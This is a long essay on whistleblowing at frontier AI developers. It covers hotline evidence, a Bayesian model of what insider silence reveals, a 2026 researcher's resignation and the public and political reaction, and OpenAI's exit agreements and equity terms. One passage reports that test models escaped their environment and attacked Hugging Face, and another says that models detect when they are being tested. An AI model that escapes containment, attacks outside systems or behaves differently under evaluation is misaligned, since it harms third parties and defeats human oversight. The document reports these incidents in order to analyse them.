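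Bad reports take up time. Simon's *Want to Stop a Whistleblower?* notes that the SEC received 5,282 tips in fiscal year 2018 and paid rewards to 13 people. That comparison exaggerates the waste, because the SEC pays only when information helps it collect at least $1 million, and a true and useful tip may not lead to a penalty that large. But the agency still had to read every tip. In Constantine Cannon's *Interview with George Washington University Professor Kyle Welch*, Welch recalls that a hotline specialist calls trivial reports "stray cats and donuts", after one caller complained about cats in the parking lot and another about not getting enough doughnuts on Donut Day.

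The law can discourage some weak reports by protecting only those about serious matters. In their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), Bullock and Arnold recommended following existing laws that protect a person who reasonably believes there is a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. An employee who has seen a model help a tester with a biological weapon might meet that standard, but one who thinks that AI will probably go badly in twenty years would not. The standard also deters some people with real but vague concerns, which is a drawback because dangers are often vague while there is still time to act.

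Motive is a poor guide to whether a report is true. In Dyck and colleagues' study, 29% of the cases with named employees involved a wrongful dismissal suit, and the economists could not tell whether the company had fired the person for speaking up or the person was taking revenge for being fired. Either way, the allegations were substantial enough for the case to pass the study's screening. A regulator that ignored resentful employees would have missed these cases.

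Money might tempt employees to make false accusations more than resentment does. Under the federal False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the US government can collect 15–30% of what the government recovers. Healthcare companies do a lot of business with the government, and employees exposed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds in the sample (41%), compared with 14% in other industries. If rewards attracted false accusations, baseless suits should be more common in healthcare, but they were less common. By the study's test, 37% of healthcare suits were frivolous, compared with 58% of suits in other industries. This is mildly reassuring, but the test covers suits by shareholders, not mistaken tips from employees.

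Vague warnings are harder to defend because outsiders cannot check them. An AI employee with a confidentiality agreement may feel able to say only that the company is being reckless. But *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* (Welch and Stubben, 2020) found that reports with few details were particularly useful to companies in avoiding lawsuits and fines. Compliance officers told Welch and Stubben that some employees submit a thin report to see who responds, and tell the whole story once they have met someone they trust. Second-hand reports were also more valuable on average than first-hand ones, because first-hand reports are often about something minor, such as a broken thermostat, while a report about a colleague is more likely to concern something like embezzlement.

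These findings support taking vague reports seriously when the recipient can call the person back and look at the records, as a manager, board member or regulator can. Someone who reads a vague warning on social media cannot, so the objection still holds for vague public statements, though not for confidential ones. To follow up a technical report, a regulator also needs staff with technical expertise, and Ganz and Koch would require agencies that receive AI disclosures to have such expertise or ready access to it.

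Some evidence suggests that authorities believe insiders. ASU Now's *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017) describes research in which a whistleblower's involvement was associated with an 8.5% higher likelihood of financial penalties for the company and a 6.6% higher likelihood of criminal sanctions against employees. Regulators also began proceedings sooner. But whistleblowers may be more likely to come forward in strong cases, which would produce the same pattern.

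But people can believe an insider's facts and still do nothing. Welch gives the example of Peter Buxtun, who learned in the 1960s that US government researchers in Tuskegee were leaving Black men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease. He objected internally in 1966 and 1968. The government convened a panel of experts, who knew the facts and decided to let the study continue. It stopped in 1972, after Buxtun went to a reporter. The premise is most reliable for dangers that the recipient already considers unacceptable. With AI, insiders will sometimes have to persuade people both that the facts are true and that they matter.

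### The gains exceed the costs

If insiders help an organisation find its problems early, companies that hear more from their employees should get into less trouble later. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) tested this using nearly two million employee reports to internal hotlines at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports later had fewer and smaller material lawsuits and government fines. Welch had expected the opposite, because it seemed intuitive that more complaints mean more wrongdoing.

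The published abstract does not give the size of the effect. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), the two professors' summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives figures from an earlier version with over 900 companies. A one-standard-deviation rise in hotline use, a fairly large difference between companies, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over the next three years. Welch said in his 2019 interview that moving from the first to the second tenth of companies by hotline use was associated with a drop in fines of at least $5–6 million. That figure covers one step near one end of the scale, so multiplying it by ten would not give a valid estimate for the whole range.

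These are correlations, and a well-run company might both encourage reports and break fewer laws without the reports preventing anything. Stubben and Welch answer that troubled companies should generate both more reports and more lawsuits, which would push the correlation in the opposite direction. That is reasonable, but it does not rule out the first explanation, because they could adjust only for differences between companies that they could measure. The data came from NAVEX Global, which sells hotline systems and so benefits from the finding. Its press release promoting the results described the research as independent (NAVEX Global, 2018).

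The reports also dealt with subjects far removed from AI safety. According to Fulcrum's *Value of Whistleblower Reporting* (2019), 55% concerned human resources, including harassment and discrimination, and 16% concerned business integrity. Because every report in the data went to the company itself, the study supports listening to employees but provides no direct evidence on the effects of going to a regulator or a newspaper. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (2017) is more relevant to outside disclosure. It used whistleblower cases obtained from the US government and found that companies facing such allegations misreported their finances less for at least two years afterwards, relative to similar companies.

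Insider disclosure also has several drawbacks, the most obvious of which is the loss of secrets. A report on a model's skill at cyberattacks may include a way to get around its safeguards, and a description of how a company trained the model could be very valuable to a rival. Bullock and Arnold accept that a very broad law might let disgruntled employees give technical secrets to competitors without being punished. They would protect warnings about danger only when the employee tells the company or an appropriate government official, and would have the government set up a secure office or hotline to receive them.

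This deals with most of the problem. An inspector can often learn that a danger exists without learning how to reproduce it, and a company loses little when a competent official reads its test results in confidence. Some risk remains, because an office that collects the most dangerous secrets of every frontier developer would be an attractive target for spies. Bommasani and colleagues believe that industry norms are so immature that companies could be much more open with little or no harm to security or trade secrets. That is plausible for reports that a company plans and edits, but less reassuring when an anxious employee decides alone which files to copy.

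The other drawback is reduced candour inside the company. Executives who expect leaks may stop writing down their doubts or leave the most sceptical people out of meetings. Safety researchers may soften their language. Sutskever sent his memo about Altman as a disappearing message because he feared a leak, and disappearing messages are a poor way to keep a record of serious allegations. This objection is awkward for supporters of disclosure, because honest discussion among staff catches most problems before anybody needs to blow the whistle.

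The evidence on how internal and external reporting affect each other is mixed. Stubben and Welch found no sign that companies with busy internal hotlines had more employees reporting them to regulators, so encouraging employees to report internally does not seem to make them more likely to go to regulators. But Welch noticed that internal reports about accounting fell shortly after the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law under which the SEC rewards tips. He drew no firm conclusion, but he worried that a large payment for reporting externally gives employees a reason to bypass the company. Protection from retaliation, without a reward, would give them less reason to do so.

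Punishing people who speak also damages candour, as the inspectors at General Motors found. Welch says managers who understand hotlines know that a mere "scent of retaliation" kills the system. A company that keeps its secrets by frightening its staff will hear less from them. The sensible way to limit both kinds of damage is to give employees a confidential route to someone competent, so that they don't have to choose between staying silent and publishing.

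The fifth premise is therefore strong for confidential reports of serious danger, where few people learn the secret and the possible harm is very large. It is weaker for public disclosure, which makes sense mainly when the danger is urgent or confidential reporting has failed.

Whistleblowers usually suffer for speaking, even when society benefits. In 82% of the cases where Dyck and colleagues could name the employee, that person had left under pressure, lost the job or had their responsibilities significantly changed. (The whistleblower stayed anonymous in 37% of all the employee cases. The paper's introduction gives 45%, but its table supports the lower figure.) Galatis said that if he had it to do over again, he wouldn't. Some employees at other companies will see what happened to people like him and keep quiet.

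### What silence shows

Fear of this kind also changes what outsiders can infer when nobody complains. Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer has a serious hidden problem. If there is one, 50 insiders know about it, and each independently speaks out with probability *q* over the period in question. If there is no problem, nobody raises a false alarm.

When a problem exists, the chance that all 50 stay silent is (1 − *q*)^50. When there is no problem, silence is certain. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the chance of a problem after the outsider has heard nothing:

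P(problem | silence) = 0.2 × (1 − *q*)^50 ÷ [0.2 × (1 − *q*)^50 + 0.8]

If each of 50 insiders would independently speak up about a real problem with probability 2%, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.98^50, or about 36%. Their silence therefore lowers the outsider's estimate of the probability of a problem from 20% to 0.073 ÷ 0.873, or about 8%, even though any particular employee was very unlikely to speak.

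If fear of retaliation cuts the probability to 0.2%, the chance of complete silence about a real problem rises to 0.998^50, or about 90%, and the formula becomes 0.181 ÷ 0.981, or about 18%. The outsider has learned almost nothing from the silence, because employees would probably have kept quiet even if there were a problem.

The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the assumptions. The least realistic assumption is independence, because colleagues talk to one another, share managers and have often signed the same contract. In the extreme case where all 50 make one joint decision, with a 2% chance of speaking, silence would lower the estimate only from 20% to 19.7%. The calculation also assumes that the outsider would hear about any disclosure, which is false if an employee tells a regulator in confidence and the regulator says nothing.

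If there is a 10% chance that someone raises an unfounded alarm, whether or not a real problem exists, the estimates after silence stay at 8% and 18%. This is because possible false alarms make silence less likely by the same proportion with or without a problem. They do, however, make a warning weaker evidence. A warning would prove there was a problem if false alarms never happened, but with them it raises the outsider's estimate from 20% to about 63% if each informed insider would speak with probability 2%. If fear has cut that probability to 0.2% and has not deterred the false alarms, a warning raises the estimate to only about 32%. Fear that mostly silences careful people therefore also makes the remaining warnings less believable.

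Restricting information has much the same effect as fear. If only 5 insiders know about the problem and each has a 2% chance of speaking up, the estimate after silence is again about 18%. A developer may have good security reasons to limit who sees a test result, but outsiders should then be less reassured by the absence of complaints.

They should be similarly careful with a company that boasts of receiving few hotline reports. NAVEX Global reported that many executive teams had told Stubben and Welch that their goal was to receive none. A company can easily reach that goal by not telling employees that the hotline exists.

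## Public warnings, resignations and leaks

News reports tend to call any insider who speaks out a whistleblower. The word covers at least four acts: stating an opinion about danger, reporting a fact that was not public, passing on documents, and resigning in protest. People often do several of these at once, but the acts differ in what outsiders can verify and in the risks the insider takes.

### Opinions, facts, documents and resignations

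An engineer who says that AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone is stating an opinion. Outsiders can confirm where the engineer works and ask whether colleagues agree, but nobody can check the number. The engineer reveals nothing confidential, so they mainly risk their reputation. Managers may trust them less, and the public may stop listening if nothing terrible happens. A non-disparagement agreement would add a legal risk, because it can forbid criticism even when it reveals nothing confidential.

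A non-public fact is more useful, because other people can confirm or deny it. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* that some staff believed Microsoft had put an updated GPT-4 into Bing before testing it properly. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was his only specific complaint in the article and that Microsoft denied it. A year later, Hagey's book described what appears to be the same episode, the test in India that the joint safety board had not approved. Kokotajlo's claim was thin, but it named a product and a company, so journalists could keep asking about it. Disclosing such a fact may breach a confidentiality agreement, and if only a few people knew it, the employer can often work out who talked.

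Documents let outsiders check a claim without relying on the insider's memory. When Frances Haugen copied thousands of pages of Facebook's internal research in 2021, the company disputed their meaning but could hardly deny that its staff had written them. The insider still chooses which documents outsiders see. Copying documents also leaves traces in a company's logs and is hard to explain away, so it is usually the most dangerous of the four acts for the insider. According to Platformer, OpenAI reportedly fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 for leaking.

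Someone who resigns in protest gives up a salary, any unvested equity and all access to the next model. Outsiders can verify that the person left and sometimes how much they gave up. If they gave up a lot, they probably mean what they say, though they may still be wrong.

### What Jacob Coxon alleged

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the AI industry. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic.

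Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities and helps to build its own successors. Nolan (2026) gives the fullest account of his posts in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they felt they had to reach superintelligence first because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. He also wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he urged other researchers to call for different conditions.

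According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon complained that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. Stanciuc points out that Coxon did not call the safety work fake.

Almost all of this is opinion. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that it would have to cut corners later. He also said that models now routinely detect when someone is testing them, which developers had already published.

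He came closest to disclosing a non-public fact when he claimed that executives and senior researchers express fears in private that they tone down for the press. He named nobody and gave no dates, and Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* notes that outsiders cannot verify the claim. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it some indirect support when he said in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that "for too long the industry lied" about AI risks.

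Coxon told Axios that he had resigned from Anthropic two months before any of his equity in the company vested, and therefore had nothing to gain from raising its valuation. He still owned equity in OpenAI, which is a reason for some caution, although his posts criticised OpenAI at least as harshly as Anthropic.

### Evan Hubinger's reply

Within 90 minutes of Coxon's first post, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He estimated the risk of human extinction from AI over the next ten years at above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one. He later stressed that the risk from current models was low, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

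The 10% figure is a personal estimate, while the lack of a plan is closer to a fact about the company. Few people were in a better position to know it, and Anthropic could refute it by publishing a plan. Outsiders learned more about Anthropic from Hubinger's reply than from Coxon's posts, although Hubinger leaked nothing. He also had more to lose at Anthropic by speaking, because he still worked there.

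Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in a post he marked as personal that developers have methods to nudge AIs towards better behaviour but "nothing that can robustly align them". He said the plan, to the extent there is one, is to make AIs good enough at alignment research to align their successors better than people can align today's models.

Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected similar statements from other current and former staff. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know how likely extinction was, but found the pace of development terrifying. These statements are good evidence that many insiders hold the beliefs Coxon attributed to them, but much weaker evidence that the beliefs are true, since these insiders read the same research and often know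 one another.

### The companies' response

Anthropic's spokesperson told City AM that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The company cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and said it supported a lawful, verifiable way for developers to pace their releases together. This response defends how Anthropic handles its current models, while Hubinger's admission was about models that do not exist yet.

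Amodei went further, publishing an essay on 12 September that argued developers should slow down. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the pseudonymous blogger paddo (2026) compared the two men's proposals and found that they agreed only about the danger. Coxon had written that the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

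The essay also promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, in a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). If both companies keep this promise, they will create a new group of insiders whose job is to report what they find.

### Congress and New York City

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee. Among the Republicans, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session.

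The leaders who controlled the House calendar did not share the urgency. The House had only four days left in session before the November election, and its Speaker planned to use them for a narrow bill on data centres. A senior Democrat was also sceptical, telling Solender anonymously that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

There was also a backlash. On 5 October Republican Senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei, citing Coxon and Hubinger. Stan (2026) reports in *‘Panic-inducing’* that Moreno could not understand how Anthropic could ask Americans to invest in a product it said might kill them. He wanted Amodei to talk more about how AI could defend the country.

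The New York City Council arranged a hearing for the same day. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported beforehand that Coxon would testify at the request of the council's speaker, Julie Menin, alongside representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed to attend after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, and the council subpoenaed SpaceX's AI unit. The hearing was a gain for people who wanted more information, because a resignation post cannot compel a company to answer questions.

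One of the bills before the council, sponsored by Menin, would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that result from their reports of violations. Coxon's posts would have earned him nothing under such a law because they did not report a violation.

### How much of the reaction Coxon caused

Other insiders had already given similar warnings, with far less effect. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Steven Adler, a safety researcher at OpenAI for four years, announced his departure in January 2025 and said he was terrified by the pace of development. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* called the letter cryptic.

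Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI the same month, made a narrower argument in *The New York Times*, unrelated to extinction. She objected to advertising in ChatGPT because people tell the chatbot about their medical fears and relationships, and advertisers could use this information to manipulate them. Readers could check this warning more easily than the others because OpenAI had announced the advertising publicly.

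Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Leike's post drew 6.1 million views and Sharma's about 1 million, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Leike was far more senior than Coxon and knew more about safety, so neither the message nor the messenger's expertise can explain the difference.

Events over the summer explain part of it. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta had similar incidents. The same month, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing development. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) noted that, just before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist,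 Jakub Pachocki, had warned that the world was unprepared. Lichtenberg adds that the public had turned against data centres earlier in the year, which made people more willing to believe the worst of the industry.

Some of the political response was under way before Coxon posted anything. Cruz pointed to a bill on catastrophic risks that he was writing with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune had said in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while", according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). Downes (2026) observed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Amodei's essay on slowing down took the Hugging Face attack as its motivating incident. Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks.

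But the incidents and the July letter had not produced this reaction on their own. Reuters found that the response was broader than after earlier warnings and included lawmakers who rarely argued about AI. Coxon therefore probably affected when Congress paid attention and how many members spoke up, though he had much less effect on the bills they were writing.

Coxon did not produce even that effect alone. The computer scientist Cal Newport found the replies from Anthropic's current staff more shocking than the resignation, and paddo thinks the replies made the posts spread. This is plausible, because Leike and Sharma did not get a public endorsement from a serving head of alignment. But it is hard to test, because Hubinger was replying to Coxon and might otherwise have said nothing that week.

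Luck may have mattered too. Lichtenberg describes the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for the process by which a belief comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against his claims.

### The complaint that warnings lack detail

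Critics have said for years that insiders' warnings give outsiders nothing to check. Platformer made this complaint about the 2024 open letter, whose signatories rarely connected their fears to particular products or decisions. In the letter, the signatories blamed confidentiality agreements for preventing them from saying more.

That excuse does not work well for Coxon. By his own account he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, so a contract was probably not holding back a story of misconduct there. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, shows how much was missing from the discussion. He uses a standard formula in which risk is the product of three things:

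risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The exposure is clear, since it is every human life, but he complains that "AI" is far too vague a name for the hazard. Davila Montenegro (2026) makes a similar point about dates in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*. Someone who predicts extinction by 2030 has to argue that dangerous abilities will exist by then, that companies will deploy them, that safeguards will fail and that everyone will die as a result. Evidence that the abilities will exist does not establish that everyone will die. Davila Montenegro accepts that Coxon said only that AI "could" kill everyone, but worries that people will repeat the warning as a deadline.

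Defenders of the warnings have two reasonable answers. The first is that insiders can testify about what people in the companies believe, and colleagues can confirm or deny it, as they did here. Marks also pointed to the break-ins over the summer, which the companies had disclosed. The second is that the main worry is the lack of a reliable alignment method, and if no such method exists, there are no results from it to leak.

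Neither answer gives a regulator much to act on. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon never told the public what to do, which is a little unfair because Coxon did suggest a temporary ban. Still, an inspector who read Coxon's posts would not know which test to examine or which decision to question. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices. If so, the most valuable thing an insider can report is a particular choice that increased the risk.

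### The complaint that fear is good for business

The other common criticism is that talk of catastrophe makes the companies' products sound powerful. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw Hubinger's post, published weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as either a blunder or "fear marketing".

The publicity-stunt theory is unconvincing as an account of what the speakers really think. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it was "demonstrably false", because the concerns go back decades, to before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, according to openparliament.ca. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, has put the chance of catastrophe at 10–20%. Coxon gave up equity that would have vested in two months. Moreno's letter also suggests that it is risky for a company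 selling shares to tell investors its product might kill them.

However, a company can benefit from a sincere warning. If staff say that AI is extremely dangerous and that their employer is the most careful developer, they are also arguing for letting that employer continue. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to assume that Amodei's concern is genuine. He objects that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to go public, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Hubinger and Coxon do not answer that objection in their statements, and Coxon would probably agree with it. Anthropic completed its share sale in November, two months after Amodei said the industry needed to slow down.

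## Confidentiality agreements and equity

Technology companies commonly ask staff to sign confidentiality agreements, usually for good reasons. But the signatories of the 2024 open letter objected to more than ordinary secrecy. For years, OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused.

### Lawful secrecy and improper silencing

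American law gives people wide freedom to sign away their rights, including the right to talk about their work. The main exception is for contracts that would violate an important public policy, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research group LawAI. A company can lawfully and sensibly use a contract to stop an engineer from giving a model's weights to a rival. But using one to keep people from telling an authority about wrongdoing or danger, or to punish them for criticism that reveals no secret, is improper silencing, though it may still be legal.

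One set of papers can do both, so it helps to separate the terms by what each prevents:

| Term | What it is | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure agreement (NDA) | A promise not to reveal confidential information | Passing on facts or documents that the company treats as secret |
| Non-disparagement agreement | A promise not to criticise the company | Damaging remarks, even if they are true and rest on public facts |
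| Clawback | A power to take back pay or shares that someone has already earned | Speaking without putting one's savings at risk |
| Company-run share sale (tender offer) | An occasion when a private company lets people sell their shares, on terms it controls | Turning shares into money, if the company leaves someone out |
| Forced arbitration | A duty to take disputes to a private arbitrator | A public trial, with the documents and testimony it can bring out |

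People who work on AI safety disagree about how much of this is acceptable. In a 2024 LessWrong discussion started by the pseudonymous user simeon_c, one participant had signed at least three NDAs with OpenAI, including one just to give a talk at its office, and thought this perfectly reasonable. The same person objected much more to non-disparagement agreements, especially secret ones, because outsiders may mistake the signer's silence for approval. Another participant replied that people with broad NDAs tend to share almost nothing about a company because they don't want to work out what the contract allows.

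### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

In its letter to people who resigned, OpenAI (2024) told anyone with vested equity to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep it. In at least two cases, however, the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks, the company warned that not signing could affect their equity.

All that employees got for signing the release was the equity they had already earned. In return they agreed to:

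- give up almost all legal claims against OpenAI, including claims about whistleblowing and retaliation, except those that the law does not let people waive;
- keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family;
- make no disparaging statement in a way likely to harm OpenAI's reputation, with no end date;
- keep a very wide range of information confidential unless the chief operating officer consented in writing;
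- take disputes to arbitration, where the loser would normally pay the winner's legal fees.

If OpenAI could prove a breach, it could take back the equity.

Under the agreement, confidential information included OpenAI's policies, operational procedures, staffing, practices and "philosophies". These categories cover most of a company's internal governance. A former employee who described how OpenAI had decided to release a model could have broken the agreement without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

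The release let people give information to state and federal agencies and take part in their investigations, but it had no exception for warning the public about a danger. Anyone who received an official order to disclose something had to notify OpenAI's human resources department.

Departing OpenAI staff with vested equity risked losing something they already owned if they didn't sign. Companies more often offer departing staff extra money for a signature, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, the researcher OpenAI fired in 2024, described something closer to that. He said he was about to receive his first equity, worth nearly $1 million, and that OpenAI offered it to him if he signed, but he refused. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thought the timing suspicious but accepted that OpenAI had at least offered something real in exchange.

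### Daniel Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts his vested equity at nearly $2 million. He estimated in a LessWrong discussion that this was about 85% of his family's net worth.

He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more. He told OpenAI he could not sign because he thought the policy was unethical, and the company accepted his decision.

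By refusing the exit agreement, Kokotajlo preserved his right to criticise OpenAI. He wrote that he wanted to keep that ability but wasn't yet sure what he would say. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had signed when he joined, which may help to explain why he gave so few details when he spoke to *The New York Times* in June.

Kokotajlo confirmed in May 2024 that he had kept the equity, according to the encyclopedia entry *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*. When he refused to sign, he could not have known that he would keep it, and neither could the colleagues who signed.

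### How the terms became public

Anyone who signed the release also promised not to reveal its terms. The journalist Kelsey Piper described the terms in Vox on 17 May 2024, and wrote that even acknowledging that the NDA existed violated it.

Altman apologised the next day. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month earlier.

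Vox then published the documents. Kwon's name was on the exit letter, and Altman had signed the papers of the holding company for staff equity. Those papers gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel a former employee's shares or block their sale. The cover page of one of them, OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), puts the company's mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Altman's signature shows that he had the opportunity to know about the threat, but it does not prove that he knew, because chief executives sign long documents without reading every clause.

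On 23 May OpenAI wrote to its former employees. NBC Los Angeles (2024) reported that the company promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and not to enforce the non-disparagement terms. OpenAI also said it would remove those terms from its standard exit papers.

OpenAI did not release former employees from non-disparagement clauses in mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees. Those excluded reportedly included Sutskever, who knew a great deal about the company. All former employees remained bound by the ordinary duty of confidentiality.

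### Shares that staff cannot freely sell

A private company can put pressure on its shareholders without taking back their shares. Employees usually have to wait for a tender offer to sell, and the company decides who may take part. Google's employees, by contrast, can sell vested stock on the market whenever company rules and the law allow.

OpenAI used this power too. When one former employee refused the first agreement and hired a lawyer, the company sent new papers warning that people who did not sign could not take part in future share sales. Altman could still truthfully say that OpenAI had never clawed back any equity, but being unable to sell equity may be little different in practice from losing it. A spokesperson later said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that OpenAI did not expect this to change, which is weaker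 than promising that it would not.

The sums have grown since then. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, about six times Google's average before it went public, after adjusting for inflation.

Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, had about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until after the company went public and a further waiting period ended. "So I'm just stuck," he told Roytburg (2026) in *‘I’m just stuck’*. He still said publicly that frontier developers were overvalued, which could only lower the price of his own shares. His case shows that illiquid equity does not silence everyone, although he was criticising the industry's finances rather than its safety.

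Jacob Coxon's equity in Anthropic was unvested, so he lost it when he left. Losing unvested equity on departure is normal and does not depend on what the person says afterwards. It may still affect when people speak, since an employee with doubts in July has good reason to wait if a large block of shares vests in September.

A stock-market listing removes some of the company's leverage over its staff. Once any waiting period has passed, Anthropic's staff should be able to sell vested shares without depending on a tender offer. They will still have a financial reason not to say anything that lowers the share price, and contract reform cannot remove that reason.

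### Why an unenforceable clause still silences people

OpenAI has said that it never took back any equity. The threat to do so could still have worked, since the company would never need to carry it out if everyone signed and stayed quiet.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined how nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) affect people who want to report wrongdoing. Its report, *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), drew on interviews with four federal agencies and six organisations with experience of such reports. Most of the specialists interviewed said that unclear or very restrictive NDAs discourage people from coming forward. Courts will probably refuse to enforce the broadest NDAs, but employees may not know that and would have to pay a lawyer to find out. Some also fear that the company will sue them even if it would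 eventually lose.

Even a small legal risk can deter a former employee from speaking. Suppose the employee has $2 million in shares, and a lawyer thinks there is a 5% chance that the company could take them. The expected loss from speaking is $100,000, before any legal fees. That figure understates the deterrent if the shares are most of the family's savings, because people will pay a lot to avoid a small chance of ruin. The employee also usually gains nothing financially by speaking. Adding the clause that creates this risk costs the company almost nothing.

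Officials at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, told GAO that some people refused to cooperate with FTC investigations, or limited what they said, because of an NDA. They said others cooperated only after telling the company under investigation, as their contracts required, which gave the company time to prepare its answers.

GAO chose its interviewees by judgement rather than at random, so its findings cannot show how many people stay silent because of NDAs. GAO also did not study AI companies in particular. But the FTC's experience is direct evidence that the problem exists, because the FTC was the agency missing the information.

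### The complaint to the SEC

In June 2024, after OpenAI had withdrawn the non-disparagement terms, one or more whistleblowers complained to the SEC about the company's contracts. Their lawyers then sent the agency's chair a letter dated 1 July, which became public on 13 July. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024), the lawyers alleged that the agreements prohibited staff from telling the SEC about securities violations and made them waive any right to a whistleblower reward. They also objected that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.

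The 2024 exit release only partly supports these allegations. It expressly allowed people to give information to federal agencies, although the clause requiring the chief operating officer's consent did not repeat this exception. It also made employees give up any money from claims an agency pursued on their behalf. A lawyer could argue that this waiver did not cover an SEC reward, but an ordinary reader might well have assumed it did. The complaint also covered other OpenAI agreements, whose wording may have been worse.

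Senator Grassley, a Republican with a long record of supporting whistleblowers, wrote to Altman on 1 August (Grassley, 2024). He asked for copies of the revised agreements, a list of employees' requests to disclose information to federal authorities, and details of any SEC investigations since 2023.

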